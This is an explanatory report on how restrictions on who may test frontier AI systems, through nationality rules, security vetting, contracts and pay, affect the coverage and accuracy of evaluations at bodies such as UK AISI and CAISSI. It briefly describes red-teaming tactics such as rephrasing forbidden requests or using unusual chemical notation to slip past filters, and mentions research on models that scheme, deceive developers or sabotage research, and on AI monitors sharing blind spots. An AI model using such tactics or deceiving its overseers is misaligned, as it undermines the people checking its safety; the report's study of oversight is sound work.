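# How restrictions on who may evaluate AI systems affect the quality of oversight

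## Who tests AI systems and what decides whether they may

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic released an AI model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without first giving access to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, although similar US organisations had access. ITPro reported this in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times, but could not confirm the reason.

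AI evaluation is the practice of finding out what an AI system can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, acquire their abilities by training on enormous amounts of text. Nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so someone has to test it. Developers test models before release, which is called pre-deployment testing, and continue afterwards. The results influence whether a model goes on sale, to whom, and with which safeguards.

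The evaluator pool for a test is everyone a company or government could in practice assign to it. An eligibility filter is any rule or circumstance that removes people from that pool, such as nationality, vetting, contract terms, required expertise or pay. There are real reasons to have filters, since a tester can leak a secret, cause an accident or work for a foreign intelligence service. But a filter also leaves fewer people, and often a different mix of people, to look for flaws. Whether a filter is worthwhile depends a great deal on the work being assigned.

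### Four kinds of work

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. A red-teamer may rephrase a forbidden request, keep pressing over a long conversation until the system stops refusing, or look for a case that the developer's policies don't settle. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, the job takes practice in attack techniques and knowledge of the subject, such as the alternative notations for a compound that a chemist knows and a filter may not recognise. Results depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity. Developers use the results to repair safeguards or to decide that a release is too risky.

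A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping with a weapon. Failures are hard to interpret. A model that does not finish a simulated attack may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions and the wrong tools. Drawing out a model's best performance, called elicitation, is a different skill from knowing virology or network security. The Frontier Model Forum reports that people who have both remain scarce.

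Developers compare the results of these evaluations with thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places the model above the threshold for meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but below the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and, based on it, released the general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

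An uplift study measures how much an AI helps with a task by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. A model can pass a virology quiz and still be of little use in a laboratory. An uplift study tests practical usefulness more directly because participants attempt the work themselves. It needs experts who can design and grade safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. It also needs participants who resemble the people the developer is worried about, because a trial with doctoral biologists cannot show what a novice would gain. The results bear on the same thresholds because they can show whether a model helps someone with basic training.

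Human feedback consists of people's ratings or comparisons of AI outputs. A rater (also called an annotator or data worker) typically reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train the model towards the answers that raters prefer, so raters shape how the model behaves well before anyone considers releasing it. Raters need a good command of the language, familiarity with the customs and facts that an answer touches on, and, for technical answers, some professional training. A person contracted as a rater may also be red-teaming, because the workers whom Anthropic engages through data platforms do safety evaluation and adversarial testing as well as choosing between answers.

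### Who does the work now

Mostly the developers do. Anthropic ran the majority of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, and outside testers contributed to its risk judgements and its launch decision. In-house staff know the system and need no negotiation over access, but their employer wants to ship the product. Developers also have a strong hold on the outside work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe companies that largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how everyone interprets the results. (Several of these researchers work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in the matter. The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite one.)

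Two government bodies do much of the official pre-deployment testing of American models: UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has also said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISSI (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). If he is right, the September exclusion removed the tester with more capacity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing an older Anthropic model the same month, after months of talks.

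Outside government, the non-profit METR specialises in testing how far models can do AI research on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its overseers. Commercial contractors sell testing to developers, and the consultancy Accenture has joined them through a partnership with Anthropic. AI companies also pay bounty hunters for each flaw they report, a practice borrowed from software security. Academics mostly have less access. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Raters usually work for a developer through an intermediary platform and may never deal with the developer's staff.

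The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could rigorously and securely assess the most advanced models. Developers can usually refuse outside testers, although Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges in their companies. Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

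### Five filters and their purposes

Nationality rules are meant to keep powerful technology, and detailed knowledge of it, away from rival states. In US export law, a foreign national is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person, so a nationality rule can apply to a British engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco as well as one in London. But such a rule does not have to cover every tester. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that UK AISI could test the earlier Mythos 5 even while Anthropic restricted it to selected US organisations. A US-only limit therefore does not by itself explain what happened with Mythos 5.1.

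In security vetting, a state checks whether a person might leak secrets, spy or give in to pressure. People who pass get clearance to see protected information. Some weapons-related tests depend on classified knowledge that the developer does not have, so a cleared tester may be able to examine threats that nobody else can. Developers also do their own vetting. For example, Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to individuals and organisations it has vetted.

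Contract terms protect trade secrets and hazardous details. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) limits what a person may reveal, and publication review gives a developer or government the right to read, delay or redact a report before it appears. These terms can also exclude academics indirectly, because a researcher whose career depends on publishing, or the university's lawyers, may refuse to sign.

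Expertise and pay affect who tests AI systems even without a written rule. Requiring expertise improves accuracy, because a tester who does not know the field can mistake a system's knowledge of general microbiology for the ability to build a weapon. Pay is set mainly to fit a budget. An institute that offers less than a developer will lose candidates to it. Pay per task also influences where raters live, because the same rate may be a poor wage in one country and a decent one in another.

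Filters also compound when they exclude different people. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people can run a certain biology test well, and that three filters would each remove half of them. If the filters work independently, 25 people remain (200 × ½ × ½ × ½). If all three remove the same people, 100 remain. Nationality and vetting probably overlap a good deal, since states rarely clear foreigners, so treating them as independent would overstate their joint effect. There is no obvious reason why a shortage of expertise would overlap with either.

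### Who may test, and what a tester may see

A tester who gets past every filter can still see very little of the model. Limits can apply to the model's weights (the numbers set by training, which in effect are the model), its reasoning traces (the text in which it works through a problem before answering) and versions without safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three depths. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and often the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives a full view of the internal states and the signals that steer training. The paper then combines these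 depths with background information and time into three access levels.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning traces, try versions without safety training | Minimal: instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
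| AL2 | Also train it on custom data, adjust how it picks words, see word probabilities | Substantial: also tool settings and internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states | Comprehensive: also contents of datasets, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in ability, or launches that hinge on the result |

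Deeper access to a model can make testing more accurate. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only ask it questions, and has time for 1,000, will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A tester who can see word probabilities can in principle estimate how likely a given answer is without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues add that white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, have uncovered harmful behaviour in openly available models that questioning missed. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted such access on a closed commercial model. Testing time can also be short. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

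Deeper access usually comes with stricter limits on who may test. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a tester who has studied its safeguards knows how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues list NDAs, personnel screening, escorted visits and on-site reading rooms among the remedies for these risks, and suggest that companies could share the most hazardous reports only with evaluators who have strong security. A university group with no secure facility might therefore qualify for AL1 but not AL3. Once a model is on sale, almost anyone can test it, but by then safeguards hide its full abilities and usage limits keep samples small.

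Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 access today, because testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. They base this on published documents and expert discussions, and nobody has tested the arrangement against a determined spy. Their scheme also ranks access by depth rather than by danger. A model version without safety training falls under AL1, the lowest level, yet a malicious tester planning a cyberattack would get far more from it than from a table of word probabilities. So there is a case for strict vetting even at AL1.

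Letting people take part in testing does not by itself give them control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests, and found that existing arrangements expanded participation more readily than they transferred authority over the evaluation. For example, a team that relies on time-limited computing credits can take part only as long as someone else keeps supplying them.

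### What good oversight consists of

Oversight quality here has five parts. Coverage is how many of the real risks get tested, including those in languages and settings the developer does not know well. Accuracy is whether the tests measure those risks correctly, without missing an ability the system has or reporting one it lacks. Independence means that the developer cannot steer the verdict through money, access or the choice of tester. Timeliness means that results arrive while they can still change a decision. Checkability means that other people can examine the methods and repeat the work. Current practice is weak on checkability. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports often leave out methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators.

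The same restriction can improve one part of oversight quality and worsen another. A tester who signs an NDA may get the internal documents needed for an accurate result, but the NDA may then stop anyone else from checking it. A security clearance may let a tester examine a classified threat, but take so long to obtain that the model is already on sale. Whether restrictions help or harm oversight therefore has no single answer.

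Measuring the effect directly would require one model, two groups of testers who differ only in whether the access rules admit them, and a reliable list of the model's flaws. Almost no study seems to have done this. Developers decide who gets in, so researchers can rarely assign access at random, and nobody has a complete list of a new model's flaws. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that it is hard to study empirically how evaluators affect the wider market, because the answers depend on what would have happened otherwise. They built a simulation instead, and treat its results as hypotheses.

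The available evidence therefore covers separately how restrictions affect who tests AI systems, how the choice of testers affects what they find, and how those findings affect decisions. Hiring rules and contracts can show whom a restriction excludes. Experiments that compare groups of testers help show whether different people find different flaws, but the experimenters, rather than a government, usually decided what access the testers had. Evidence on whether findings change decisions comes partly from the events of 2026 and partly from inspection in other industries, which has a longer record but is only loosely comparable to AI testing.

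## How a smaller or less varied group of testers changes what is found

Nobody has run the ideal experiment on how restricting who may test AI affects what testers find, but part of the answer follows from arithmetic. A filter that removes ten testers may eliminate most of what the group would have found, while a different filter that removes ninety may eliminate almost none of it.

### The chance that someone finds a flaw

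Suppose that tester *i* finds a given flaw with probability pᵢ, and that each tester succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that everyone misses the flaw is then the product of their individual chances of missing it. So the group finds it with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose 100 testers examine a model that gives a dangerous answer only when the question uses an unusual chemical notation. Ninety are generalists, each with a 0.2% chance of finding the flaw, and ten are chemists, each with a 20% chance.

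| Group | Calculation | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 90 generalists, 10 chemists | 1 − 0.998⁹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ | 91% |
| Half of each | 1 − 0.998⁴⁵ × 0.8⁵ | 70% |
| 100 generalists | 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ | 18% |
| 10 chemists alone | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | 89% |

Losing half the people costs 21 percentage points. Swapping ten chemists for ten generalists costs 73, although the group is as large as before. (A random halving won't always leave exactly five chemists. Averaged over every possible draw, the figure is 68% rather than 70%.)

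This result depends on the hundredfold gap in skill. Headcount would matter more than composition if each chemist had a 4% chance of finding the flaw and each generalist had a 2% chance. Halving the group would then lower the chance of detection from 89% to 67%, while replacing the chemists with generalists would lower it only to 87%. The real gaps surely vary from flaw to flaw, and nobody has measured most of them.

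The last row of the table supports restriction. The ninety generalists add less than two percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, so a developer worried about leaks could exclude them and lose little. But the ten chemists are experts only in chemistry. If the flaw lies in how the model discusses suicide in Portuguese, and each chemist has a 0.2% chance of finding it, the ten together have about a 2% chance. A small expert team therefore suits a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the developer knows which danger it is looking for, but is much less suited to open-ended red-teaming.

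### Testers who miss the same things

The formula assumes independence, and real testers aren't independent. People with the same training, language or employer tend to try the same things.

Suppose the average skill is still 20%, but the testers all have the same education. It prepares them to find half of all flaws, and each tester has a 40% chance of finding any one of these. None of them can find the other half. Ten such testers find a flaw 50% of the time, compared with 89% for ten independent testers of the same average skill. Adding ninety more with the same education raises the group's chance by about a third of a percentage point. Adding one outsider instead, with a 20% chance of finding any flaw, raises it by ten points.

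Voting theory has a similar result. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the probability that a majority vote is right approaches certainty as the jury grows, provided the jurors are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Ladha showed in 1992 that positive correlation between the voters weakens the theorem, as *When Agents Disagree* (2026) recounts.

A developer short of eligible people might use AI testers, since visa rules don't apply to them. But AI models share blind spots too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports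 the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports more dramatic figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief about the world. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of shared blind spots. All three studies used models that are now old, though the two 2025 papers found a trend towards more similar mistakes as models improved. Using one company's model to test its successor may therefore add less than the number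 of AI testers suggests.

### Does variety beat ability?

If shared blind spots do so much harm, a mixed group of moderately good testers might outperform a group of the best. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) argued that this can happen, and their result is now a standard citation in favour of diverse teams.

Hong and Page's simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a program with three step lengths, each between 1 and 12. It steps forward whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a group, the next solver starts from wherever the last one got stuck, and the search ends when no member can improve on the current point. Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by how well they did alone. Over 50 trials,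 the ten best working together scored 92.6 on average, and ten chosen at random scored 94.5. The best solvers used many of the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page's theorem assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every solution short of the best, at least one solver can move on to another, and that one solver is better than all the others. Given enough draws from such a population, some randomly chosen group will outperform an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

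In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. The theorem as printed is false because it fails when two points have the same value, and Thompson gave a counterexample with only four points. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but the repaired version shows very little. The proof lets the random group grow until it almost certainly contains every type of solver, and by assumption all the types together always succeed. The "best" group fills up with copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson compares this to picking fifty people at random from six job applicants, which makes sense only if the employer can clone them. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups with the highest possible diversity, on Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group,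 and concluded that randomness explained the random groups' success.

That last objection has not held up well. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation, and random groups won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. They then assembled groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and those groups clearly beat the random ones. Hong and Page's measure did not capture this because it compares lists position by position, so it treats a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2. Groups therefore benefit from covering the available methods, and random selection provides much of that coverage. In a further replication, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of the random groups had all twelve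 steps between them and could therefore try every one.

Thompson's complaint about the theorem has fared better. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof but call its conclusion a weak existence claim about very large groups, from which nobody can responsibly infer how to staff a real team. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, goes further and offers a rival theorem, without clones, in which ability wins. (Romaniega still counts diversity as one important factor among others.)

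Hong and Page's use of "best" is also a problem, because doing well once on a completely random landscape does not predict doing well again, so the top solvers are just the luckiest ones. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar, skill began to carry over from one landscape to the next, and the top performers narrowly outperformed the random groups. Allowing a wider range of step lengths put the random groups ahead again. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that ability matters more in small groups on simpler tasks, while variety matters slightly more in large groups on complex ones.

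The simplest part of Hong and Page's argument, that a group gets stuck only where all its members get stuck, applies to AI testing. The advice to prefer random people to skilled ones does not apply, because the solvers in the original simulation differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing for variety sacrificed almost no skill. Dropping a virologist from a virology test sacrifices far more. A sensible recruiter would set a minimum level of skill for each kind of test and then choose people who cover a range of fields, languages and methods. Ranking everyone on a single exam would be a mistake, since the top scorers on one task are likely to approach it in similar ways.

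Hong and Page distinguish differences in how people solve problems from differences in identity, such as nationality, and their model includes only the first. A rule that restricts testers by nationality narrows the search to the extent that people from different countries test differently, and experiments would be needed to measure how much they do.

How a group combines its results also matters. In red-teaming, a developer can check a reported flaw by repeating the prompt, so it can keep every genuine finding without the testers having to agree. But deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold requires a single verdict, and discussion can lead a mixed group to abandon the right answer. In experiments with groups of AI models, *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that mixing models usually improved the average result but made groups more likely to lose their best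 member's initial answer. When no member was initially correct, more varied groups gained more, and human groups showed the same pattern. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), copies of the best single model beat a mixed group, but deliberation among the copies did no better than averaging that model's separate answers. A panel judging a threshold would do well to record each expert's view before any discussion.

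### What bug bounties suggest about numbers

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software. The number of bugs found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. At that rate, a programme with half as many researchers finds about 47% as many bugs.

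Under the detection formula, with independent testers of similar skill and a fixed stock of flaws, doubling the testers can at most double the expected number of findings. It will usually do less, because some newcomers find what others have already found. Something else must therefore explain an exponent above 1. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each recruit sets off a cascade of discoveries and attracts further researchers. Another possibility is that companies with more bugs, or more money, draw bigger crowds. The study compares different programmes and did not assign researchers to them at random, so the exponent can't show what would happen if a given company halved its own pool. It does suggest that these programmes were not close to running out of bugs, since findings had not levelled off even in the largest crowds.

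Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one bug bounty programme. Later finds earned higher rewards, but the chance of making them fell faster than the rewards rose, so researchers moved on to new programmes. Discoveries also slowed with time after launch, roughly as t^−0.4, so the rate in the sixteenth week was about a third of the first week's. Maillart and colleagues infer that researchers complement one another and are not interchangeable. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well.

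That advice is hard to follow under strict eligibility rules. If each new tester needs months of vetting, an organisation will naturally keep the testers it has, even after they run out of new ideas about the system. Maillart and colleagues similarly note that selecting participants for invitation-only bounties is costly and shrinks the pool. Bounty hunters differ from AI evaluators in an important way, though, because most work from outside on products already on sale and usually see nothing secret until they find a flaw. Even so, Maillart and colleagues worry that some will sell what they find on the black market.

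### When one more tester is worth the risk

Every added tester brings some chance of a leak or an accident. Suppose the present group finds the flaw with probability D, and a newcomer would find it with probability p, independently of the others. The newcomer then raises the group's chance by p(1 − D). Let V be the harm avoided by finding the flaw in time, q the chance that the newcomer causes a leak or accident, L the harm that this would do, and c the cost of pay, vetting and supervision. The newcomer is worth admitting if

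p(1 − D)V > qL + c

With several possible flaws, the left side becomes a sum over all of them. (Strictly, a secret that someone else has already leaked can't leak again, so qL is slightly too high.)

The table below applies this to the earlier group, with V set at $10 million and c left out. It shows the highest chance of a leak at which the newcomer is still worth admitting. The dollar figures are invented.

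| Newcomer | Present group | Added chance of finding the flaw | Acceptable leak risk if L = $1 million | Acceptable leak risk if L = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 100 generalists | 16.4 points | Any | 1 in 610 |
| Chemist | 90 generalists, 10 chemists | 1.8 points | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Generalist | 100 generalists | 0.16 points | 1 in 61 | 1 in 61,000 |
| Generalist | 90 generalists, 10 chemists | 0.018 points | 1 in 560 | 1 in 560,000 |

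The acceptable risk in the last column varies nearly a thousandfold, depending only on what the new tester can do and who is already in the group. A single standard of trustworthiness for every tester will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

More sensitive material raises L, the harm from a leak, which is a reason to admit fewer testers. But it often raises V, the harm from a missed flaw, as well. If a model might help someone build a weapon, a leaked recipe and an undetected flaw could both be disastrous, and if V and L both grow tenfold, the condition hardly changes. Sensitivity justifies tighter admission only where it raises L faster than V. Access to a model's weights is a clear example, since a thief who copies them has the whole model. A tester who works through a chat window can do much less damage, so limiting what testers see is an alternative to limiting who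 they are, although it may also lower p.

Vetting can make a larger group worthwhile. Suppose every available tester has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, V is $10 million and L is $1 billion. If each tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the best number to admit is four, who together have a 59% chance of finding the flaw. If vetting costs little and lowers the chance of a leak to 1 in 10,000 per tester, the best number is fourteen, who have a 96% chance of finding it. This assumes that fourteen capable people can pass the vetting.

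The developer often decides how many testers to admit. A leaked trade secret hurts the company, while much of the harm from an undetected flaw falls on other people, so a company weighing only its own losses will admit too few testers. When testers could leak hazardous biological information, the company may instead admit too many, because the public would also suffer most from the leak. The chance of a leak also depends on testers' incentives. Maillart and colleagues recommend making it easy to submit bugs and get paid, so that fewer people are tempted to sell them elsewhere.

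### Why vetting does not select for skill

Vetting is meant to estimate q and reveals almost nothing about p, since someone with a spotless background may be bad at red-teaming. If trustworthiness and skill are unrelated among the applicants, vetting removes skilled and unskilled testers at about the same rate. A check that removed half of the original 100 would then lower detection from 91% to about 70%.

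Choosing testers for skill conflicts with screening them for risk when the experience that makes someone good at testing also makes them look risky. A person who would notice a dangerous answer in Persian has probably lived among Persian speakers and may have relatives in Iran. Companies hire ethical hackers because they think like attackers, and some of these hackers learned to do so in ways that look bad in a background check. There is less conflict in a field like nuclear weapons design, where much of the detailed knowledge belongs to people a state has already cleared. Excluding everyone else from a test that depends on this knowledge loses little, because they would have almost no chance of finding anything, and it lowers the risk of a leak, which would be extremely harmful.

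Mistakes in vetting fall mostly on honest people because most applicants are honest. If one of 1,000 applicants would leak, a check that catches 80% of leakers but wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else would turn away about 100 honest people for an 80% chance of stopping the leaker. The risk per admitted tester would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500, which may well justify the rejections for sensitive work. How much the rejections reduce the chance of finding flaws depends on who is rejected. If the check wrongly rejected one in ten of each kind of tester in the original group of 100, the chance of finding the flaw would fall from 91% to 89%, but if the ten people rejected were the chemists, it would fall to 16%.

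## Hiring rules, vetting and pay at government testing bodies

UK AISI and CAISI both test American models before release, but they have very different nationality rules for recruits. A machine-learning engineer from Brazil could join UK AISI on a sponsored visa but could not become a CAISI employee. Vetting and pay further reduce the number of candidates available to both bodies.

### Britain: residence matters more than nationality

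According to UK AISI's *Careers* page, the institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. For non-technical roles it follows the civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, settled status under the EU scheme or another listed qualification. A French policy analyst who has just moved to London would probably be ineligible. These rules might exclude people who would have drafted advice to ministers or negotiated with developers over access, so they can affect what is done with test findings even though they don't restrict who runs the tests.

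Vetting requirements vary by role, and some roles need only a basic pre-employment check. The British system has four levels relevant to this work.

| Check | What it is for | Recent UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Confirms identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record | None stated |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts that could be useful to terrorists, for example through access to certain sites | 2 years or more |
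| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to secret material | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to top secret material; includes a long interview and a review of finances | 10 years or more |

Residence requirements exist because investigators need records to check, and they can't easily get them from a country whose police and banks won't answer questions. An engineer who moves to Britain at 30 will therefore usually be 40 before becoming eligible for Developed Vetting (DV), whatever passport they hold.

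AISI's job advertisement *Expression of Interest- Red Team* describes a team with three parts. One looks for models that deceive their developers or sabotage research, one attacks the safeguards against misuse, and one tests the measures that companies use to contain a misbehaving model. Recruits must pass a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). AISI also has a "strong preference" for people who are eligible for Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) clearance, and some roles require higher clearance. Applicants can be of any nationality, but those arriving from abroad are at a disadvantage because they lack the two years of UK residence usually needed for CTC. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often managers waive the preference, which the advertisement doesn't specify.

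Most AISI offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Ordinary civil service pay scales do not go that high, so AISI adds a "technical allowance" to a base salary. At the lowest level, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the total. The allowance is normal pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. For the best-paid staff, the contribution is therefore worth about 15% of total pay.

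The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recruits for related work on much stricter terms. In June 2026 it advertised for an offensive security researcher to design and assess new AI-enabled methods of cyberattack, in close collaboration with the government. Candidates had to be eligible for developed vetting (DV). They also had to list their current nationality, nationality at birth, any other nationalities, town of birth and where they had lived for the past ten years. The institute warned that foreign connections and place of birth could also rule people out. The post paid £45,505 to £51,465 on a two-year contract.

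The lowest salary on AISI's red team is about 26% higher than the highest salary for the Turing post, although the Turing post requires practical experience of offensive security, a record of research output and ten years of residence. Deep machine-learning expertise is welcome but not required, which may be sensible if security specialists with clearance can learn about AI on the job. But people who meet all the conditions can earn more elsewhere, and the Turing has few ways to replace those who leave because it can't recruit abroad.

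### The United States: citizenship first, then clearance

CAISSI's parent body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* states that employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Most federal jobs are in the competitive civil service, which a 1976 presidential order limits to citizens and US nationals. The citizenship requirement excludes permanent residents, although US export law treats them like citizens. An Indian engineer with a green card may handle a controlled model at Anthropic but cannot take a job testing it at CAISSI.

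The citizenship rule is less strict for some people who work at NIST without being its employees. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Robotics Engineer* notice, for an associate to help run its public evaluations of generative AI, lists US citizenship as preferred. SURA's *NIST PREP Research Associate in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Robotics Engineering* appears to advertise the same post, which runs through an academic collaboration programme and pays $75,000 to $85,000. This route may let foreign researchers work on NIST's open evaluation research, but not on its tests of unreleased models.

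Some CAISI posts required a clearance as well. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026), open for two weeks in February, advertised a job comparing what AI models can do with the methods of real attackers. Applicants had to already hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which covers top secret material and specially protected intelligence (sensitive compartmented information). In practice this limited the post to people with recent careers in the military, the intelligence agencies or their contractors.

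The effect of a security clearance rule depends on where people with the needed skills have worked. Past official counts put the number of Americans eligible for top secret access above one million, and many of the country's best offensive hackers learned their skills in government, so the rule may exclude rather few people who could do the cyber half of this job. It is likely to exclude a larger share of the experts in getting the best performance out of a language model, because most of them have worked at AI companies or universities, where few people need a clearance.

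CAISI seems to have recognised this in biology, where it split the work between two posts. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, from May 2026, required citizenship and a current TS/SCI clearance for a post that included coordinating with other agencies. NIST listed no clearance requirement for a separate post building tests for specialised biological models. That recruit writes software, assembles datasets and calculates uncertainties, none of which obviously needs intelligence reports. This split lets a body hire from a wider pool for most of a test and keep cleared staff for the part that uses classified information.

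NIST filled all these posts under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". It used the same wording for the post that didn't require a clearance, which suggests that the clearance rule didn't cause the shortage.

Long waits help explain the requirement that applicants already hold a clearance. In 2025 a new top secret clearance typically took around eight months, long enough for a developer to release a model and perhaps its successor. Requiring a current clearance lets new staff start sooner but shrinks the pool of applicants. The other solution is to hire early and let people do unclassified work while they wait, which requires money and a stable hiring plan.

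Testing AI systems for nuclear risks is even more restricted. Under the Atomic Energy Act, detailed information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. Access to the most sensitive information requires a Q clearance from the Department of Energy, so cleared staff at the department and its laboratories must do at least part of the testing.

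CAISI's employment conditions also affect its testers' independence. NIST required the cyber specialist to file a confidential financial disclosure every year, a reasonable precaution in case a tester owns shares in a developer. But the post could also come with a one-year trial period. The employee would lose the job at the end of that year unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest", and the agency could consider its own needs and interests in deciding. A tester in that position has a reason to avoid results that superiors would find awkward. There is no evidence that this has happened at CAISI.

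### How public pay compares with company pay

The main posts compare as follows.

| Post | Nationality | Vetting | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI red team | Any may apply | BPSS; eligibility for CTC strongly preferred | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute offensive security researcher | Current and past nationality can rule people out | Eligibility for DV | £45,505–£51,465 |
| CAISI AI research scientist | US citizen | None listed | $120,579–$195,200 |
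| CAISI cyber offence specialist | US citizen | Current TS/SCI | $121,785–$197,200 |
| CAISI chemical and biological lead | US citizen | Current TS/SCI | $121,785–$197,200 |

The research scientist's pay range comes from NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice of December 2025. It is 1% below the range for the two posts that required a clearance, which NIST advertised the following year. An ordinary annual pay rise would account for the difference, so CAISI seems to have paid nothing extra for a clearance, although defence contractors often do. The maximum comes from a general cap that ties the top of most federal salary scales to Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials. Because of this cap, NIST could not simply outbid a company for an exceptional candidate.

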